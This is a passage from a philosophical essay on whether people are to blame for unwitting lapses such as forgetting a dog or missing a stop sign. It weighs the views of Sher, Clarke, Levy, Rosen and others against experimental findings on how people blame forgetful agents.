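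Sher's reply to the charge of unfairness is sound as far as it goes, but the people judging her must be right that she herself could have remembered, not just that most people would have. The reply therefore depends on his standard, and in particular on the word "could".

He had earlier tried a bolder answer. In a 2006 article, "Out of Control", he argued that people like Alessandra do control their unwitting wrongs in a sense, because their own beliefs, desires and attitudes explain why they fail to see what they are doing. Levy (2007), in *Restoring Control*, objected that if Alessandra's absorption in the dispute explains why she was unaware of the dog, it thereby explains why she had no control over leaving it there. Levy allows that unconscious control may exist, but it would consist in unconscious representations guiding what we do, and a thought that is absent cannot guide anything.

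Levy is right about this. In *Who's in Charge Here?* (2008), Sher conceded that it is linguistically awkward to call such acts within our control, though he defended the thought behind the phrase. According to Benchimol, by the time of *Who Knew?* he had given up the claim that responsibility requires control. He kept an idea that had made control seem important, that when someone controls her conduct, we can trace it to her and not to her circumstances. Sher thinks we can often trace conduct to her even when she did not control it.

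Levy doubts even that. He describes Eileen and Eleanor, two psychologically identical women who campaign against racism and have worked hard to overcome a slight bias they picked up from their society, which takes attention to suppress. One day Eileen, through no fault of her own, is too tired or distracted to suppress it and treats someone unfairly, while Eleanor remains attentive. Only luck separates them, so Levy concludes that Eileen is not to blame. Alessandra could similarly complain that only luck separates her from the many owners whose schools happened to be well run that day.

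If bad luck excused Eileen, it would also excuse people we blame. Suppose two clerks are equally greedy, but only one comes across an unlocked till, and he empties it. We still blame him. Levy could answer that the clerk made a conscious choice, but then Eileen is excused by the absence of choice rather than by bad luck, and he and Sher disagree about whether the absence of choice is an excuse.

His better argument starts from the view, held by many scientists and philosophers, that consciousness makes information available to parts of the brain that otherwise work in isolation from each other. If so, only conscious deliberation lets the whole person influence what she does. On this view, Eileen's act came from a small part of her that the rest of her opposed, and Alessandra's love for her dog had no influence on what she did that afternoon. Sher's condition requires only that "some combination"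 of constitutive traits cause the failure, so he can accept all this and deny that it matters. He can point out that when a kind man deliberately says something cruel in a temper, his kindness may have had no more influence than Alessandra's love did, and we blame him anyway.

Levy classed Sher with those who hold people responsible for whatever expresses their real selves, even if they did not control it. In his 2008 reply, Sher distinguished his position from theirs. Alessandra's case shows one difference, since her forgetting may come from her powers of concentration without expressing any opinion about dogs.

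*In Control* (Simkulet, 2014) argues that blame requires control, but that Sher's characters are still to blame for risks they knowingly took earlier. If Julian knew how easily he gets distracted, he should have set an alarm, or paid someone to slap him in the face forty minutes into the trip. If he had no idea that a romantic evening could distract him so much, he is blameless, but Simkulet thinks such ignorance would be bizarre.

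It would not be very bizarre in a pilot who had made the crossing for years without an alarm or an accident. The proposal also puts the blame in the wrong place, as tracing often does. Julian's passengers were relying on him to look where he was going. They would be angry that he didn't, and would think about the alarm later, if at all.

### A lapse that happens only once

We have assumed that Alessandra had never before forgotten anything important. It is therefore hard to see how forgetting the dog could stem from her character, since she normally remembers important things.

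Benchimol makes a version of this objection using Henrietta, an office manager who has never broken a rule. While waiting to enter a parking garage, she suddenly realises that she could follow the next car through the gate without paying, and she does so, to her own astonishment and delight. Her desire to cheat is not one of the states that regularly shape her thinking, so Benchimol infers that Sher must clear her of responsibility, which seems absurd. But Henrietta knew that she was breaking a rule. If she also knew that this was wrong, her awareness satisfies the condition in *Who Knew?*, whether or not the desire was typical of her. Constitutive traits matter only when the person acts without such awareness, so the objection needs a case like Alessandra's.

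Sher can say that Alessandra's lapse need not be regular, as long as the traits that produced it are. An obliging man who says yes to every request might one day promise the same evening to two people. Even if he has never done so before, it is entirely like him. Similarly, Alessandra's devotion to her children and her concentration are present every day, but on this day she faced an unusually long dispute.

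The reply works for this version of the story, but it raises a problem. Alessandra has surely been absorbed in other things on other afternoons and still remembered the dog. Her traits were the same then, so something else must explain why she forgot this time. It might be the length of the meeting or a brief memory failure that no trait explains. Sher could count the memory failure as part of her self, since he includes physical states in the self. But then almost any lapse in a healthy person will come from the self, and the requirement will exclude little besides lapses caused by things like concussions. If he does not count it, some forgetful people are blameless because of a detail of brain function that nobody who blames them knows or asks about. In 2006, Sher himself was unsure about one such case, doubting whether a driver's rapid processing of what he sees is part of his character.

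Ordinary people do not seem to care much whether a lapse is typical of the person they are blaming. In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues told participants about Randy, who promised to bake a cake for a close friend's birthday and burned it because his mind was elsewhere. Some read that Randy was forgetful, others that he was conscientious and rarely distracted. The researchers also varied whether he could easily have brought his attention back to the cake. Participants rated how much the friend should blame him on a scale from 1 to 7. When he could easily have refocused, the conscientious Randy scored 4.93 and the forgetful one 5.26, a difference that was not statistically significant. When he couldn't, the scores fell to 3.55 and 3.84. A second experiment, in which a man misses his bus stop and leaves a friend waiting, had much the same result.

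So people readily blame a man for an uncharacteristic lapse, as Sher says they do. Further experiments suggest why the man's character made no difference overall. People saw forgetfulness as a flaw, which increased blame, but they also assumed that a forgetful man had less control at the time, which reduced blame by about as much. The increase fits poorly with Sher's view that someone can be fully to blame for a bad act without any bad trait behind it. Whether Randy could have refocused his attention had a large effect on blame, which supports Sher's standard much more than his requirement that the lapse come from the self.

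### Owning a lapse and being to blame for it

Suppose the lapse really is Alessandra's own. We can still ask why that should make her blameworthy, since many things come from who we are without reflecting badly on us.

Benchimol develops this objection with another of Sher's characters, Father Poteet, a good driver who has to merge onto a busy freeway from a very short lane. He decides in an instant that he has room to pull in ahead of an eighteen-wheeler, but he is wrong. The truck jackknifes across four lanes and many people are badly hurt. Benchimol supposes that the decision came from Poteet's confidence in his quick judgments, his nervousness when a decision gets complicated and his belief that assertive driving is safer. None of these is bad in itself, so blaming Poteet amounts to saying that good or neutral parts of him produced a bad decision. Benchimol can't see how a bad decision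 produced in this way reflects badly on Poteet himself.

Sher designed his theory to have this feature because he thinks that if blame required a bad trait, we could not blame good people for acting badly. His example of a good person who is to blame for acting badly is Celeste, who is generous and sympathetic but has lately become enthusiastic about the power of searing honesty. When she meets someone who is unattractive and self-conscious about it, she gives a speech about facing up to the misfortune of ugliness.

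Benchimol answers that a person can be good overall and still have faults, such as an obsession with honesty that makes her careless of people's feelings. This is convincing about Celeste but much less so about Alessandra. Loving one's children and concentrating hard are not faults, and forgetting one important thing in a lifetime does not make someone a forgetful person. So either Alessandra is blameless or blame does not require a flaw.

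Sher's own condition makes the objection stronger because it covers foolish acts as well as wrong ones. Imagine a chess player whose love of attack makes her miss an obvious threat to her queen. She needed to see the threat and could have seen it, so she is responsible for a foolish move in exactly the way that Alessandra is responsible for leaving the dog. Yet nobody should resent the chess player, and she needn't feel guilty. On Sher's theory, the only difference between the two cases is what the women did, since only the dog matters morally. Both failures came from who the women are, so that can't explain why guilt is fitting in only one case.

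Sher can reply that nothing more is needed. On his account, to blame someone is to believe that she acted badly and to wish that she had not, and both attitudes are reasonable if the bad act was Alessandra's own. This reply is consistent and may well justify blame in his sense. But we can have the same belief and wish about a loving owner while thinking that she has no reason to feel guilty. Sher has shown that the lapse is Alessandra's, but not yet that she is to blame for it in the sense that makes guilt or resentment fitting.

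Tognazzini's worry about the word "responsible" therefore has some force against the theory as well as the cases. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he suspects that each sense of the word may have its own requirements about what a person must know, and he asks which of these requirements Sher has identified. Sher's remarks about Poteet do not answer the question, because he does not distinguish between saying that people would hold Poteet responsible, that they would blame him and that he might be liable to punishment.

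The worry does not explain away the reactions themselves. Irving and colleagues asked how much Randy's friend should blame him, which is closer to asking about resentment than about credentials or prison, and the answers were well above the bottom of the scale. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven experiments with 6,181 participants in which people who attributed a failure to forgetting were ordinarily judged more harshly than they otherwise would have been. This also counts against the idea that "I forgot" is usually a decent excuse. Participants may have inferred that someone who forgets doesn't care, as defenders of the quality-of-will view would expect, but they also tended to believe that the person could and should have prevented the failure.

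That belief matches the standard in Sher's condition and does not concern where the lapse came from. One could also drop constitutive traits and say that Alessandra is to blame because she was able to remember, was obliged to, and had no excuse for forgetting. Randolph Clarke proposes roughly this view.

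## The view that failing to use an ability is enough for blame

Ann is driving to a friend's house along a route she has not taken before. She isn't drunk or speeding. She is watching the road, but not closely enough, because she is also thinking about her work. She has just realised how to solve a problem that had bothered her for days. She misses a stop sign, hits another car and kills one of its passengers. In *Accounting for Failure*, Clarke argues that Ann is morally to blame for this death, although we need not suppose that she cares too little about safety or too much about her work.

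Clarke takes a second case from the philosopher Ayars. Marie, an experienced engineer, has to decide whether to close a bridge while it is loaded with weights in a stress test. Closing it is costly, but she always does so when she thinks a test is too risky, and she usually judges correctly. This time she fails to conclude that she should close it, though the evidence is extremely clear and she is fully capable of drawing that conclusion. The bridge collapses and kills a pedestrian. Clarke stipulates that nobody is pressing her to keep the bridge open and that she isn't arrogant, lazy or overconfident. She isn't reckless either, since a reckless engineer would have seen the risk and gone ahead anyway.

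Clarke holds the capacity view, on which one can be to blame for failing, without excuse, to use an ability one has, even if one cares enough. He blames both Ann, who fails to see something, and Marie, who fails to conclude something, because each wronged someone by failing, without excuse, to do what she could easily have done. On his view, the passenger's family can fittingly be angry with Ann, and if the pedestrian's family eventually forgive Marie, they will be forgiving someone who is to blame. Clarke also blames loving parents who forget a baby in a hot car, so he would presumably blame Alessandra.

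In *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, Clarke gives a condition he thinks is enough for blame when a morally responsible agent unwittingly omits to do something she ought to do. She is to blame if she was free to do it and her unawareness fell below a cognitive standard that applied to her, given her abilities and situation. His example is forgetting to buy milk on the way home because he was thinking about a paper. He regularly remembers such plans for hours or days while thinking about other things, and nothing extraordinary happened on the drive, so forgetting fell below the standard for him. The standard is not a duty to remember, because he doesn't regard remembering as an action. Nor is it an ideal, since remembering the milk would be ideal even for people with severe memory loss.

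Clarke's standard resembles the one in Sher's condition, and Clarke acknowledges Sher's influence. But Clarke does not require that the person's constitutive traits cause the lapse, so this view avoids Sher's difficulty with lapses that happen only once. Alessandra's excellent record made it hard for Sher to trace her forgetting to her character, but for Clarke the same record is good evidence that she was able to remember.

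Clarke, in *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, argues that Ann could have noticed the sign even though something caused her not to, because being caused not to do something is different from being prevented from doing it. An attractive offer may cause me to leave my job without making me unable to stay. A stroke would have taken away Ann's ability to notice the sign, and so would an overgrown shrub in front of it. If a meteorite had exploded ahead of her, she might have kept the ability but had an excuse for not using it. Thinking about work is unlike any of these cases. Clarke adds that keeping one's attention on something is often an activity, as when we try to stay alert during a talk in a warm room, so Ann could have done it.

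That makes Ann's case look easier than Alessandra's, because we can't remember things at will the way we can sit up and concentrate. But Ann also had to realise that her attention had dropped, and Clarke accepts that realising something is not an action. Both cases therefore depend on abilities that work without our deciding to use them. Clarke still counts these abilities as ours, and the capacity view needs to explain why their failures should count as ours too.

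### Secure competence

He finds one in the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. We do many things so reliably that, in Raz's words, we "do not need to assess our chances of success" before we do them. Raz calls this range of activities a person's domain of secure competence. It includes locking the front door for most adults and stopping at stop signs for most drivers. Within the domain, we are responsible for whatever results from our powers of responding to reasons, whether those powers work or fail, unless something such as sleep, drugs or amnesia has suspended them.

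Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, uses Raz's example of a driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car in front to explain the point of including failures. The driver didn't forget for a reason, so a theory that makes people responsible only for what they do in response to reasons cannot explain his responsibility. Raz can explain it, because the forgetting is a malfunction of a power the driver ordinarily relies on. Raz needs to show only that this power malfunctioned and that nothing had suspended it, not that the driver could have remembered on that particular morning, which is hard to establish about anyone.

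Raz thinks we have reason to accept responsibility for such failures. Our sense of who we are depends partly on what we can trust ourselves to do, which is why losing abilities to a disease like Alzheimer's can feel like losing oneself. A driver who says that forgetting the brakes had nothing to do with him is disowning his ability to remember them as well as his mistake. When other people hold him responsible, they recognise that he is normally good at remembering them.

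The capacity view, like Sher's, connects a lapse with the self. Sher looks for traits that produced the lapse, while Raz and Clarke see the lapse as a failure of an ability that belongs to the person, so nothing about her character needs to explain it.

It isn't obvious how reliable someone must be for a task to fall within the domain. Greenberg discusses a suggestion by Ori Herstein, which he illustrates with a rugby player who succeeds with 90 per cent of her kicks at goal but usually misses from far inside her own half. Herstein would include only the kicks that fall within her stable rate of success. Stopping at a sign surely falls within Ann's, but a 90 per cent kicker sometimes misses easy kicks, and somebody who drives for forty years will probably miss a sign. That doesn't excuse Ann by itself, because anyone who makes enough promises will probably break one out of selfishness, and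 we still blame them for it. But the selfish person could have kept that promise by choosing differently, whereas no choice would have guaranteed Ann a lifetime without lapses.

### Slips and vigilance

The capacity view is most plausible for people who already know everything they need. Amaya, in *Negligence*, separates these people from those who lack some information or cannot see that a moral standard applies to them. His example is Annie, who knows that her lunch guest is allergic to peanuts but, running late, fries the chicken in peanut oil. If she didn't think of the allergy while cooking, a reminder would have been enough, whereas she would have needed to be taught if she had never learned that peanut oil contains peanuts. Amaya calls the mistake that a reminder would have prevented a performance mistake. He thinks it is fair to hold Annie to account for it, because the standard she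 fell short of is her own competence.

Some of these mistakes are what Amaya calls slips. In one example, Randy promises to buy groceries for his wife's party on the way home. He cares about the party as much as anyone would, but he becomes absorbed in his thoughts and drives straight home out of habit. He intended to stop and never changed his mind, so what he did does not reflect the balance of his motives. Because slips are common, it is hard to dismiss mere lapses as something philosophers invented.

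In *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas suggest that the ability that fails in such cases is vigilance, the capacity to become aware of relevant considerations when one needs them. In their version, Randy has promised to bring a friend some bourbon. Nobody can attend to everything, so people act largely from habit and store their plans for later, tied to cues such as the sight of the liquor store. Randy had the capacity for vigilance but did not use it well enough. Faye, by contrast, is broke and walks past a shop where she would have won a large cash prize as the millionth customer. She could easily have gone in, but she has not failed in vigilance, because she has never had any information about the prize.

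Murray and Vargas think the demand on Randy is reasonable because he wants to be someone his friends can rely on, and he invited this friend to rely on him. He could have declined, as a hopeless navigator can decline to lead a tour. They say they differ from Raz in giving more weight to how reliable people actually are than to how reliable people think they are.

This view explains well why Randy's friend may criticise him, but less well why Randy should feel guilty. Murray and Vargas say they are not trying to settle when specifically moral responses are appropriate. A team may reasonably demand that its kicker make the easy kicks, since she wanted the job and is good at it, but missing one is not in itself something she should feel guilty about.

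### Faults of will and dropped vases

Clarke needs a way to distinguish Ann from the kicker and from a careful guest who drops a valuable vase. Holding a vase is well within most people's secure competence, and dropping it harms somebody. Yet Clarke thinks an attentive, well-motivated guest is not morally to blame.

According to Clarke, the difference is that Ann's failure is a fault of will and the guest's is not. Philosophers usually find faults of will in what people desire, value or care about. Clarke also includes failures of rationality in the beliefs, intentions and other attitudes that can figure in deliberation and decision. Marie's belief about the bridge is irrational given her evidence. Ann values driving safely but irrationally fails to stay vigilant. A parent who forgets the baby has a plan to drop her off, but at the turning the plan does not lead to an intention to turn now.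 Their concerns are as they should be, but they fail to act on them. The guest makes no mistake in thinking or deciding, and the failure is only in his fingers.

Ayars objects, as Clarke reports, that the forgetful parent is more like the guest. The parent's memory is not under his rational control, and when it fails, the glitch is no more his fault than a slip of the fingers. On Ayars's narrower version of the capacity view, people are to blame only for failing to use rational capacities, so Marie may be to blame but the parent may not be. Gideon Rosen, who holds the quality-of-will view, also argues that glitches excuse many negligent people.

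Clarke's main reply is that Marie's misjudgment could equally be a glitch. Her mind usually moves from the evidence to the right conclusion, but she doesn't directly control whether it does. This is a good reply to Ayars, who wants to blame Marie, but it has no force against Rosen, who can accept the comparison and excuse her as well.

Clarke also replies that calling a failure a glitch already suggests that it wasn't the person's fault, which is what the objection was supposed to show. If someone adds that Marie's faculties failed her merely through bad luck, he answers that we take credit for our successes even when luck helps us. But this credit is not moral praise, since nobody morally admires Ann for the thousands of stop signs she has noticed. Clarke could say that people seldom earn praise for doing what they owe to others, such as refraining from theft, but do earn blame for failing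 to do it. That is true, but it doesn't let us infer blame for failures from credit for successes.

Clarke's distinction between Ann and the guest also holds in a harder case than the vase. Suppose a nurse drops a newborn baby. If her grip loosened because her mind had wandered to the weekend, she is like Ann, and many people would think her right to feel guilty. If she was concentrating fully and her fingers gave way, few would think so, although the baby is just as badly hurt. Clarke can explain this difference by saying that in the first case she fails to respond to an excellent reason to pay attention, whereas in the second the failure is in her fingers, which don't respond to reasons.

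But we also fail to respond to reasons when nobody's welfare is at stake. A chess player who overlooks a threat to her queen is irrational by her own standards, but she has no reason to feel guilty. Clarke therefore also requires that the failure wrong someone. The chess player is not morally to blame because she wrongs no one, and neither is the guest, who may harm someone without being irrational. To explain why guilt is fitting when someone wrongs another person through an irrational failure, Clarke relies mostly on our judgments about Ann and Marie, saying that they have killed people and not failed a maths quiz. Someone who doubts those judgments will want a further reason.

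### What an unused ability says about a person

Greenberg doubts that failing to use an ability is enough for blame. He thinks it may make someone responsible for a harm, in the sense of being answerable for it, without showing that the harm reflects badly enough on them to deserve blame. The criminal-law theorist A. P. Simester had already made this objection to H. L. A. Hart, who thought that courts may punish negligent people if they had the normal capacities to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use them. Simester argues that Hart shows only that a person had a chance to avoid the harm, not why she missed it.

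Greenberg compares two couples. In *State v. Williams*, an American manslaughter case from 1971, Native American parents did not take their infant to a doctor for an infected tooth. They thought it was only a toothache, and they feared that the authorities would take him away, a fear that probably had some basis at the time. The tooth became gangrenous and he died. They had recognised illness in him before and sought treatment, so they were able to see the danger. The legal scholar Stephen Garvey invented the other couple, Sam and Tiffany, for comparison. They are rich and well educated. They have some inkling that their child is seriously ill, but they never quite believe it because they are busy planning "the party of the decade", and their child dies too.

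Greenberg thinks that Sam and Tiffany are to blame but the Williamses are not. A defender of Raz might say that fear put the danger beyond the Williamses' secure competence. Greenberg replies that we can imagine Sam and Tiffany as so self-absorbed that seeing the danger was just as hard for them. If difficulty excused the Williamses, it would excuse Sam and Tiffany too. Merely saying that the Williamses had an excuse would not help without an explanation of what makes something an excuse.

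He therefore proposes a hybrid theory. Someone is culpable for what she does or fails to do if and only if:

1. it results from the working or malfunctioning of her powers of responding to reasons, within her domain of secure competence; and
2. the way those powers worked or malfunctioned manifests ill will or insufficient good will.

Sam and Tiffany meet both conditions, since they failed to see how ill their child was because they did not care enough about him. The Williamses meet only the first. Greenberg keeps that condition because he thinks a bad will is not enough for blame either. He mentions a man who, after a blackmailer drugged him, acted on desires that he said he would otherwise have resisted. The man's action expressed a bad desire, but the drug had blocked his capacity to respond to reasons.

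The comparison shows that two people can fail in the same task, with the same general ability to succeed, and differ greatly in blameworthiness. It doesn't show that people who care are never to blame. The Williamses were under frightening pressure, which many people would count as an excuse, and Clarke accepts that stress can excuse at least in part. He can also deny that self-absorption excuses anyone merely because it makes noticing harder, though he would then need to explain which difficulties do excuse. Alessandra and Ann are better tests because they had no such fear. Greenberg thinks blame is out of place for Alessandra too, since "we all have our off days", but Clarke disputes that judgment.

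The hybrid theory agrees entirely with Arpaly and Schroeder about mere lapses, because anyone whose concern is as it should be does not meet the second condition for blame. Greenberg notes that Daniel Miller sketches a different hybrid, in which a person's capacity determines whether she is to blame and the quality of her will determines how much. That view is much closer to Clarke's position, and it would let us blame Alessandra while blaming a callous owner more.

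Clarke has a more direct answer to the demand for good will. In *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, he points out that Strawson described us as demanding that people show good will, which requires more than having it. Ann may have all the regard for other drivers that she should, but she doesn't express it by stopping. Clarke grants that resentment may not fit in such a case, though he thinks that anger does. If resentment doesn't fit, part of the case for moral blame is lost, and the rest depends on whether Ann's guilt and the family's anger are responses to a moral fault. The distinction between having and showing good will cannot alone establish that they are, because the nurse whose fingers gave way also failed to show good will in what she did. It must also matter that Ann could have shown it, and Greenberg asked why it does.

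### Experiments that vary how much someone cares

At this point in arguments about fittingness, both sides tend to appeal to what people ordinarily think. *Responsibility for forgetting* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments that tested whether people blame a forgetful man less if he cared about what he forgot.

In the first experiment, 281 participants read about Randy, whose wife asks him to buy ingredients for a close friend's birthday cake on his way home. He agrees, but is distracted by a phone call about work, drives past the only store that sells them and gets home too late to go back. In the high-care version he wants to get the ingredients, while in the low-care version he dislikes the store and doesn't want to go. The researchers also varied how stressful the phone call was. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the failure was Randy's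 fault, that his wife could fairly blame him and that he should feel guilty.

In the second experiment, Randy had clearer reasons for caring or not caring, and 399 participants judged how much fault, blame, guilt and moral responsibility he had. In the third, 387 participants read that he forgot to submit a travel form for a conference his boss wanted him to attend. He was either eager to go or not very interested, and the call that distracted him was about either his father's admission to hospital or a spare football ticket.

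In Murray and colleagues' first experiment, average ratings of fault, blame and guilt were above the midpoint of the scale. According to Clarke, this was generally true across the three experiments, even when Randy cared a lot. How much he cared made little difference to the ratings. The table gives the effect sizes for blame and guilt as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers associated with one factor after accounting for the other.

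| Experiment | Care: blame | Stress: blame | Care: guilt | Stress: guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cake ingredients | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.013 (not significant) |
| 2. Cake ingredients, revised | 0.034 | 0.152 | 0.017 | 0.113 |
| 3. Travel form | 0.003 (not significant) | 0.360 | 0.029 | 0.296 |

Every effect of care was in the expected direction, with more blame and guilt for the Randy who cared less. The researchers write in their abstract that how much he cares does not affect people's judgments. That claim is too strong, and they concede in the paper itself that the results do not confirm it. A small effect of care on top of substantial blame is closer to what Miller's hybrid view would predict.

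The results count against the quality-of-will view as a description of common sense, but less than they first appear to. The experiments varied how much Randy cared about the errand, not how much he cared about his wife or his friend. In the second experiment, the low-care Randy thinks the cake is unimportant because he and his wife have already put so much effort into the party, which does not suggest indifference to anyone. The third experiment concerns his interest in a conference. Murray and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that Randy was not obliged to care about. A defender of the quality-of-will view could say that both versions of Randy had adequate moral concern, and so would not expect a large difference in how much people blame them.

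The same defender must still explain why people blamed either of them. She might say that participants inferred something about Randy's priorities from what distracted him. Forgetting a form over a football ticket suggests different priorities from forgetting it because your father is in hospital. Murray and colleagues reply that if people had been using stress as a sign of what Randy cared about, his stated level of care should have mattered more. But his stated care was about the errand, so their reply is not conclusive. An experiment that varied his love for his wife and kept the distraction the same would be a better test, and it would be better still if forgetting led to serious harm.

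### Whether people blame caring agents by mistake

Some defenders of the quality-of-will view accept that people blame caring agents but argue that this blame is mistaken. Talbert thinks that we wrongly infer a lack of concern from the harm, and offers a tentative explanation. As social creatures, we care a great deal about whether others respect us, and this may make us so alert to disrespect that we sometimes see it where there is none. Unwitting omissions are likely to seem disrespectful because they cause harm and it is often unclear why they happened.

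Clarke replies that Murray and colleagues' participants made no such mistake. In the second experiment, they rated the caring Randy's concern for the ingredients at about 5.8 out of 7 and the uncaring Randy's at about 2, and they still blamed the caring one. Clarke also cites Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless's observation that parents who forget a child in a hot car blame themselves severely, though they presumably don't think they lacked love for the child. The parents' self-blame is stronger evidence than the participants' judgments. Participants were right about Randy's concern for the ingredients, but nobody asked them how much he cared about his wife, and they may have assumed that he took her for granted. A grieving parent is unlikely to make a comparable mistake about their love for their child, although their guilt could be unfitting for some other reason.

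Levy offers a different explanation in *Methodological conservatism and the epistemic condition* (2017), which could hold even if everyone judges correctly how much Ann cares. Human beings survive by cooperating, but each of us can gain by letting others do the work. Levy suggests that blame evolved to pick out those who deliberately cheat, so that others could punish them and remove the gain from cheating. If so, he thinks, we implicitly hold that people are directly to blame only for harm they expected or wanted their actions to cause. Since we can't see into each other's minds, we judge by what people do, and an accidental failure can look enough like cheating to trigger blame. The feeling may persist after we learn that the person meant well, and then we are mistaken by our own standards.

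Clarke doubts that a mechanism for detecting cheats would have to be a mechanism for blame. People can protect themselves from a cheat by refusing to deal with him, without punishing him. They can also blame without punishing, as they do when they blame the dead. More importantly, he denies that we could work out whom we ought to blame from the evolutionary purpose of blame. There is nothing wrong with doing a handstand, for example, even though our hands did not evolve for it.

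Levy could answer that he is appealing to a standard people already accept, not to the purposes of evolution. But then he needs evidence that they accept it, and their responses to Randy's case suggest that they don't. If people still blame Randy after correctly reporting that he wanted to do what he forgot, the simplest explanation is that they don't believe blame requires an intention to do harm. Even if the evolutionary story were true, it would not show otherwise, since a disposition that evolved to catch cheats could now reflect a broader standard. Levy rejects the implicit theory, along with all our other blaming, because he thinks we should never blame anyone. That scepticism would clear Sam and Tiffany as well as Ann.

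## What a lapse is if nobody is to blame for it

Suppose the quality-of-will view is right that Ann, who missed the stop sign, is not to blame for the death of the passenger in the other car. She still can't speak to the passenger's family as a witness to the crash could. Saying "I'm sorry for your loss, but I care about road safety as much as anyone" would only make things worse, even if it were true. Philosophers who think people like Ann are blameless disagree about what she should say instead, because they disagree about what she did.

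### Rosen on pure negligence

In *The Problem of Pure Negligence* (2021), Gideon Rosen asks how a negligent act can express ill will. Someone who knowingly harms another person shows by that choice how little the victim matters to him, but a negligent person's conscious choices may give every reason its proper weight. Rosen therefore looks for the ill will in the causes of the act. On his account, a negligent act expresses an insufficiently good will when the person has such a will and it helps cause what she does, and he thinks almost any causal connection is enough. The easy cases are foreseeable results of earlier culpable wrongdoing. Rosen concentrates on the hard cases, which have no such history, and especially on people who act from implicit bias or other unconscious motives.

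This is looser than Gunnemyr and Touborg's definition, which also requires that the poor quality of will make the result more secure. In Levy's example, Eileen is a tired campaigner whose slight bias leads her to treat someone unfairly. On Rosen's account, her act manifests ill will despite all her efforts to suppress it. If we still hesitate to blame her, he thinks, the reason must be that she doesn't meet some further condition on blameworthiness. But ill will plays no part in what Alessandra does, so on his view her forgetting is a glitch for which she is not to blame.

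Rosen's chapter also discusses a Due Care View and a Defect View. Going by their names, people would be blameworthy on the Due Care View for taking less care than they owed, and on the Defect View for some flaw that made them careless. On either view, someone whose concern was adequate might still be blameworthy. Rosen resists this conclusion because a failure to think of something is often only a glitch.

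He also uses an "evaporation heuristic". Judging by its name, the test is roughly to imagine resenting someone, add a fact about how the harm came about, and see whether the resentment evaporates. If it does when we learn that the person cared enough, it was presumably a response to a lack of concern. Ophelia's anger about the unanswered email would pass this test, since most of it would go away if she believed what Gail says about Amina. The result is mixed for parents who leave a baby in a hot car. Onlookers may stop being angry when they learn how devoted the parents were, but they may do so out of pity. The parents still feel guilty, although they have known all along that they loved the child.

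Clarke objects that Marie's misjudgment could equally be a glitch, but this doesn't refute Rosen, because he can excuse her too. The parents' guilt is more of a problem for his account. Clarke quotes Gary Watson, who opposes punishing such parents but thinks that "there is something to forgive". If Watson is right, Rosen's account leaves out whatever the parents want forgiven.

### Mere moral failure

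Julie Tannenbaum tries to find something for the parents to answer for without blaming them. In *Mere moral failure* (2015), she describes a woman who has promised to collect a friend from the airport but takes the freeway, forgetting about the roadworks there. After a long wait, the friend pays for an expensive taxi. Tannenbaum thinks the woman was obliged to help and neither satisfied nor violated that obligation. Most people would instead say either that the woman violated it or that her only obligation was to try, which she satisfied.

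In *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, Tannenbaum (2018) argues that a person violates an obligation only if her failure comes from a blameworthy condition in her. Often this condition is too little regard for others, as with a spouse who finds birthdays unimportant and makes no effort to remember them. But Tannenbaum also blames a well-meaning nurse who is so confident of his memory that he doesn't write down the doctor's instructions, and who then gives a patient the wrong dose. Arpaly and Schroeder, by contrast, blame people only for ill will or indifference. A mere moral failure, for Tannenbaum, involves no blameworthy condition. For example, a man carrying a friend's child into a restaurant watches the wet floor so as not to slip. He could look up but on this occasion forgets to, and he bangs the child's head on a low lamp.

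On this account, there is still a need for repair. Unlike the other diners, the man has something to make up for and someone to make it up to. Tannenbaum thinks we have no name for the feeling that fits his situation, which differs from both guilt and the regret of someone who causes harm without failing in any obligation.

Alessandra does not fit the account neatly. Tannenbaum's examples are "simple" lapses, which have nothing morally relevant behind them and, she says, do not come from being absorbed in something else. Alessandra was absorbed in the dispute at the school. But it would be harsh to call that a blameworthy condition, so she doesn't seem to have violated her obligation either.

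Clarke considers these cases from the victim's side. The passenger had a claim on Ann not to be killed by her bad driving. Ann did not meet that claim, so she wronged the passenger and therefore did wrong. She was able to see the sign, so she did not merely miss a better option that nobody could have known about. Clarke thinks Tannenbaum has assumed that an act is wrong only if some earlier fault explains it.

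Clarke is right that Ann did wrong. Someone who could easily have given another person what she owed him, and didn't, has wronged him in any ordinary sense. Tannenbaum is especially vulnerable to this objection because she thinks guilt involves believing that one did the wrong thing. If Ann did do the wrong thing, that belief is true, and Tannenbaum has lost her reason for saying that guilt is out of place. She could reply that guilt also involves believing that the wrong came from a fault in oneself. Clarke would deny this, but he hasn't proved it false, and people can do wrong and have an excuse. So his objection defeats Tannenbaum's argument without showing that Ann is to blame. Tannenbaum's claim that Ann owes the family some kind of repair still holds either way.

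### Taking the blame on

Elinor Mason thinks that in some cases of inadvertent wrongdoing, mostly between people who are close to each other, the wrongdoer is not blameworthy in the ordinary way but should take responsibility for what she did. Doing so makes her blameworthy in a way she was not before, which Mason calls extended blameworthiness. Clarke reports that Mason regards taking responsibility as morally optional, and says that a person "can avoid blameworthiness by refusing to take it on".

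Many decent people do behave somewhat like this. If Alessandra tells her children that it was her fault and she should have remembered, they may be glad she didn't use her excellent record as an excuse, even if it would have been a good one.

Clarke doubts that any kind of moral blameworthiness depends on the wrongdoer's acceptance, which is a good objection. He also says that Ann is to blame whether or not she takes responsibility, but this only restates his view. If Ann refuses to take responsibility, Mason has to say that the family's anger is inappropriate, but would have been appropriate if Ann had been more generous. Yet people usually get angrier with someone who refuses, because they think she is denying something true. Mason can't easily say that the refusal wrongs the family, since she thinks Ann is permitted to refuse. It is also unclear what she would say about Ann and the passenger,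 who were strangers. She seems to have described a good way to treat people one has harmed rather than a second kind of blameworthiness.

### Blame for poor skill

In an earlier account, which he has since had doubts about, Björnsson treats mere lapses as failures of skill. People notice things, remember them and solve mathematical problems more or less skilfully, and someone who does one of these badly can kick himself for it. He contrasts this "skill blame" with moral blame, which involves guilt and indignation.

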